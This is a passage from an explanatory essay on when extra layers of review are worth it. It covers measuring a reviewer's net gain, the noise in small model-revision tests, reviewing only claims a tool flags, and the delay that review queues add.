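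A stricter rule is to drop a layer when its measured gain reaches zero. Companies can do this for each stage of a forecast by measuring "forecast value added". But small gains are hard to distinguish from noise. A reviewer who fixes six claims in a hundred and spoils four raises accuracy by two percentage points, and it takes about 1,000 graded claims to tell that from no gain with reasonable confidence. If the next reviewer fixes three and spoils 2.5, it takes nearly 9,000. Most companies will never have that many graded claims for a fourth reviewer, so they will have to guess whether the most doubtful layers help.

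Small tests can mislead. On a set of 40 problems, Bilal's team found that Ministral-8B with eight answers scored 45.0% after two rounds of revision. Runs with three, four and five rounds scored 35.0%, 42.5% and 40.0%. Someone who tried only two and three rounds would conclude that the third round did serious damage, but much of the difference could be luck.

The average effect can also be the wrong measure, since revision in Ling's experiment improved answers on average but damaged the best ones. This suggests a third rule, which is to review only the doubtful items. Suppose a report has 1,000 claims, of which 900 are right, and a checking tool flags 200 claims, including 60 of the 100 wrong ones. The same reviewer, with a recovery rate of 30% and a harm rate of 5%, would produce these results.

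| What the reviewer reads | Fixed | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 claims | 30 | 45 | −15 |
| The 200 flagged claims | 18 | 7 | +11 |
| 200 claims chosen at random | 6 | 9 | −3 |

A reviewer who would make the work worse by reading all of it improves it by reading only the fifth that the tool flags. But that gain comes entirely from the flags, and 40 wrong claims never reach a reviewer. These will tend to be the plausible ones, since a tool flags what looks odd. Checking a random sample of the unflagged claims against their sources would at least give an estimate of how many wrong claims the tool misses.

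### The cost of waiting

Even a layer that improves the work may not be worth the delay. *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (apenwarr, 2026), by the software executive Avery Pennarun, offers its title as a rule of thumb and attributes nearly all of the added time to waiting. In his examples, a bug fix takes 30 minutes to write and about five hours to get through a colleague's review. It takes about a week if a team of architects has to approve a design first, and about three months if another team has to find room in its schedule.

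He presents this as something he has seen repeatedly, without data or theory to support it, and the factor of ten is surely not constant. One real measurement comes from Soylent, where shortening a paragraph took workers a median of about two minutes of work and 18.5 minutes of waiting. The wait was about nine times as long as the work, but that was the total for all three steps. If each step had multiplied the time by ten, the paragraph would have taken more than a day.

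If the delay is mostly waiting, the arrangement of reviewers matters as much as their number. Three people who each take two days to get to a report delay it by six days if they review in series and two if they review in parallel, provided that one of them is responsible for the whole report, as the safety lead was in the AI teams described earlier. Automatic layers add almost no waiting. The ICLR system took about a minute per review and cost about 50 cents.

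On this view, faster drafting doesn't help much, because the colleague's review still takes five hours even if a model writes the bug fix in three minutes instead of 30. apenwarr concludes that companies need fewer reviews, and that a reviewer's real job is to make each kind of comment unnecessary. For example, programmers used to argue about spacing and indentation in reviews until automatic formatting tools ended that. He doesn't recommend just dropping reviews, since mistakes get more expensive as a company grows.

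A common reply is that review also spreads knowledge, which error counts don't measure. The study of GitHub conversations described earlier gives this some support, since developers adopted suggestions that passed on project knowledge more often than any other kind, though it didn't measure how useful that knowledge was later. But a review meant mainly to teach doesn't have to delay the change, because a colleague can read the change the day after it is merged.
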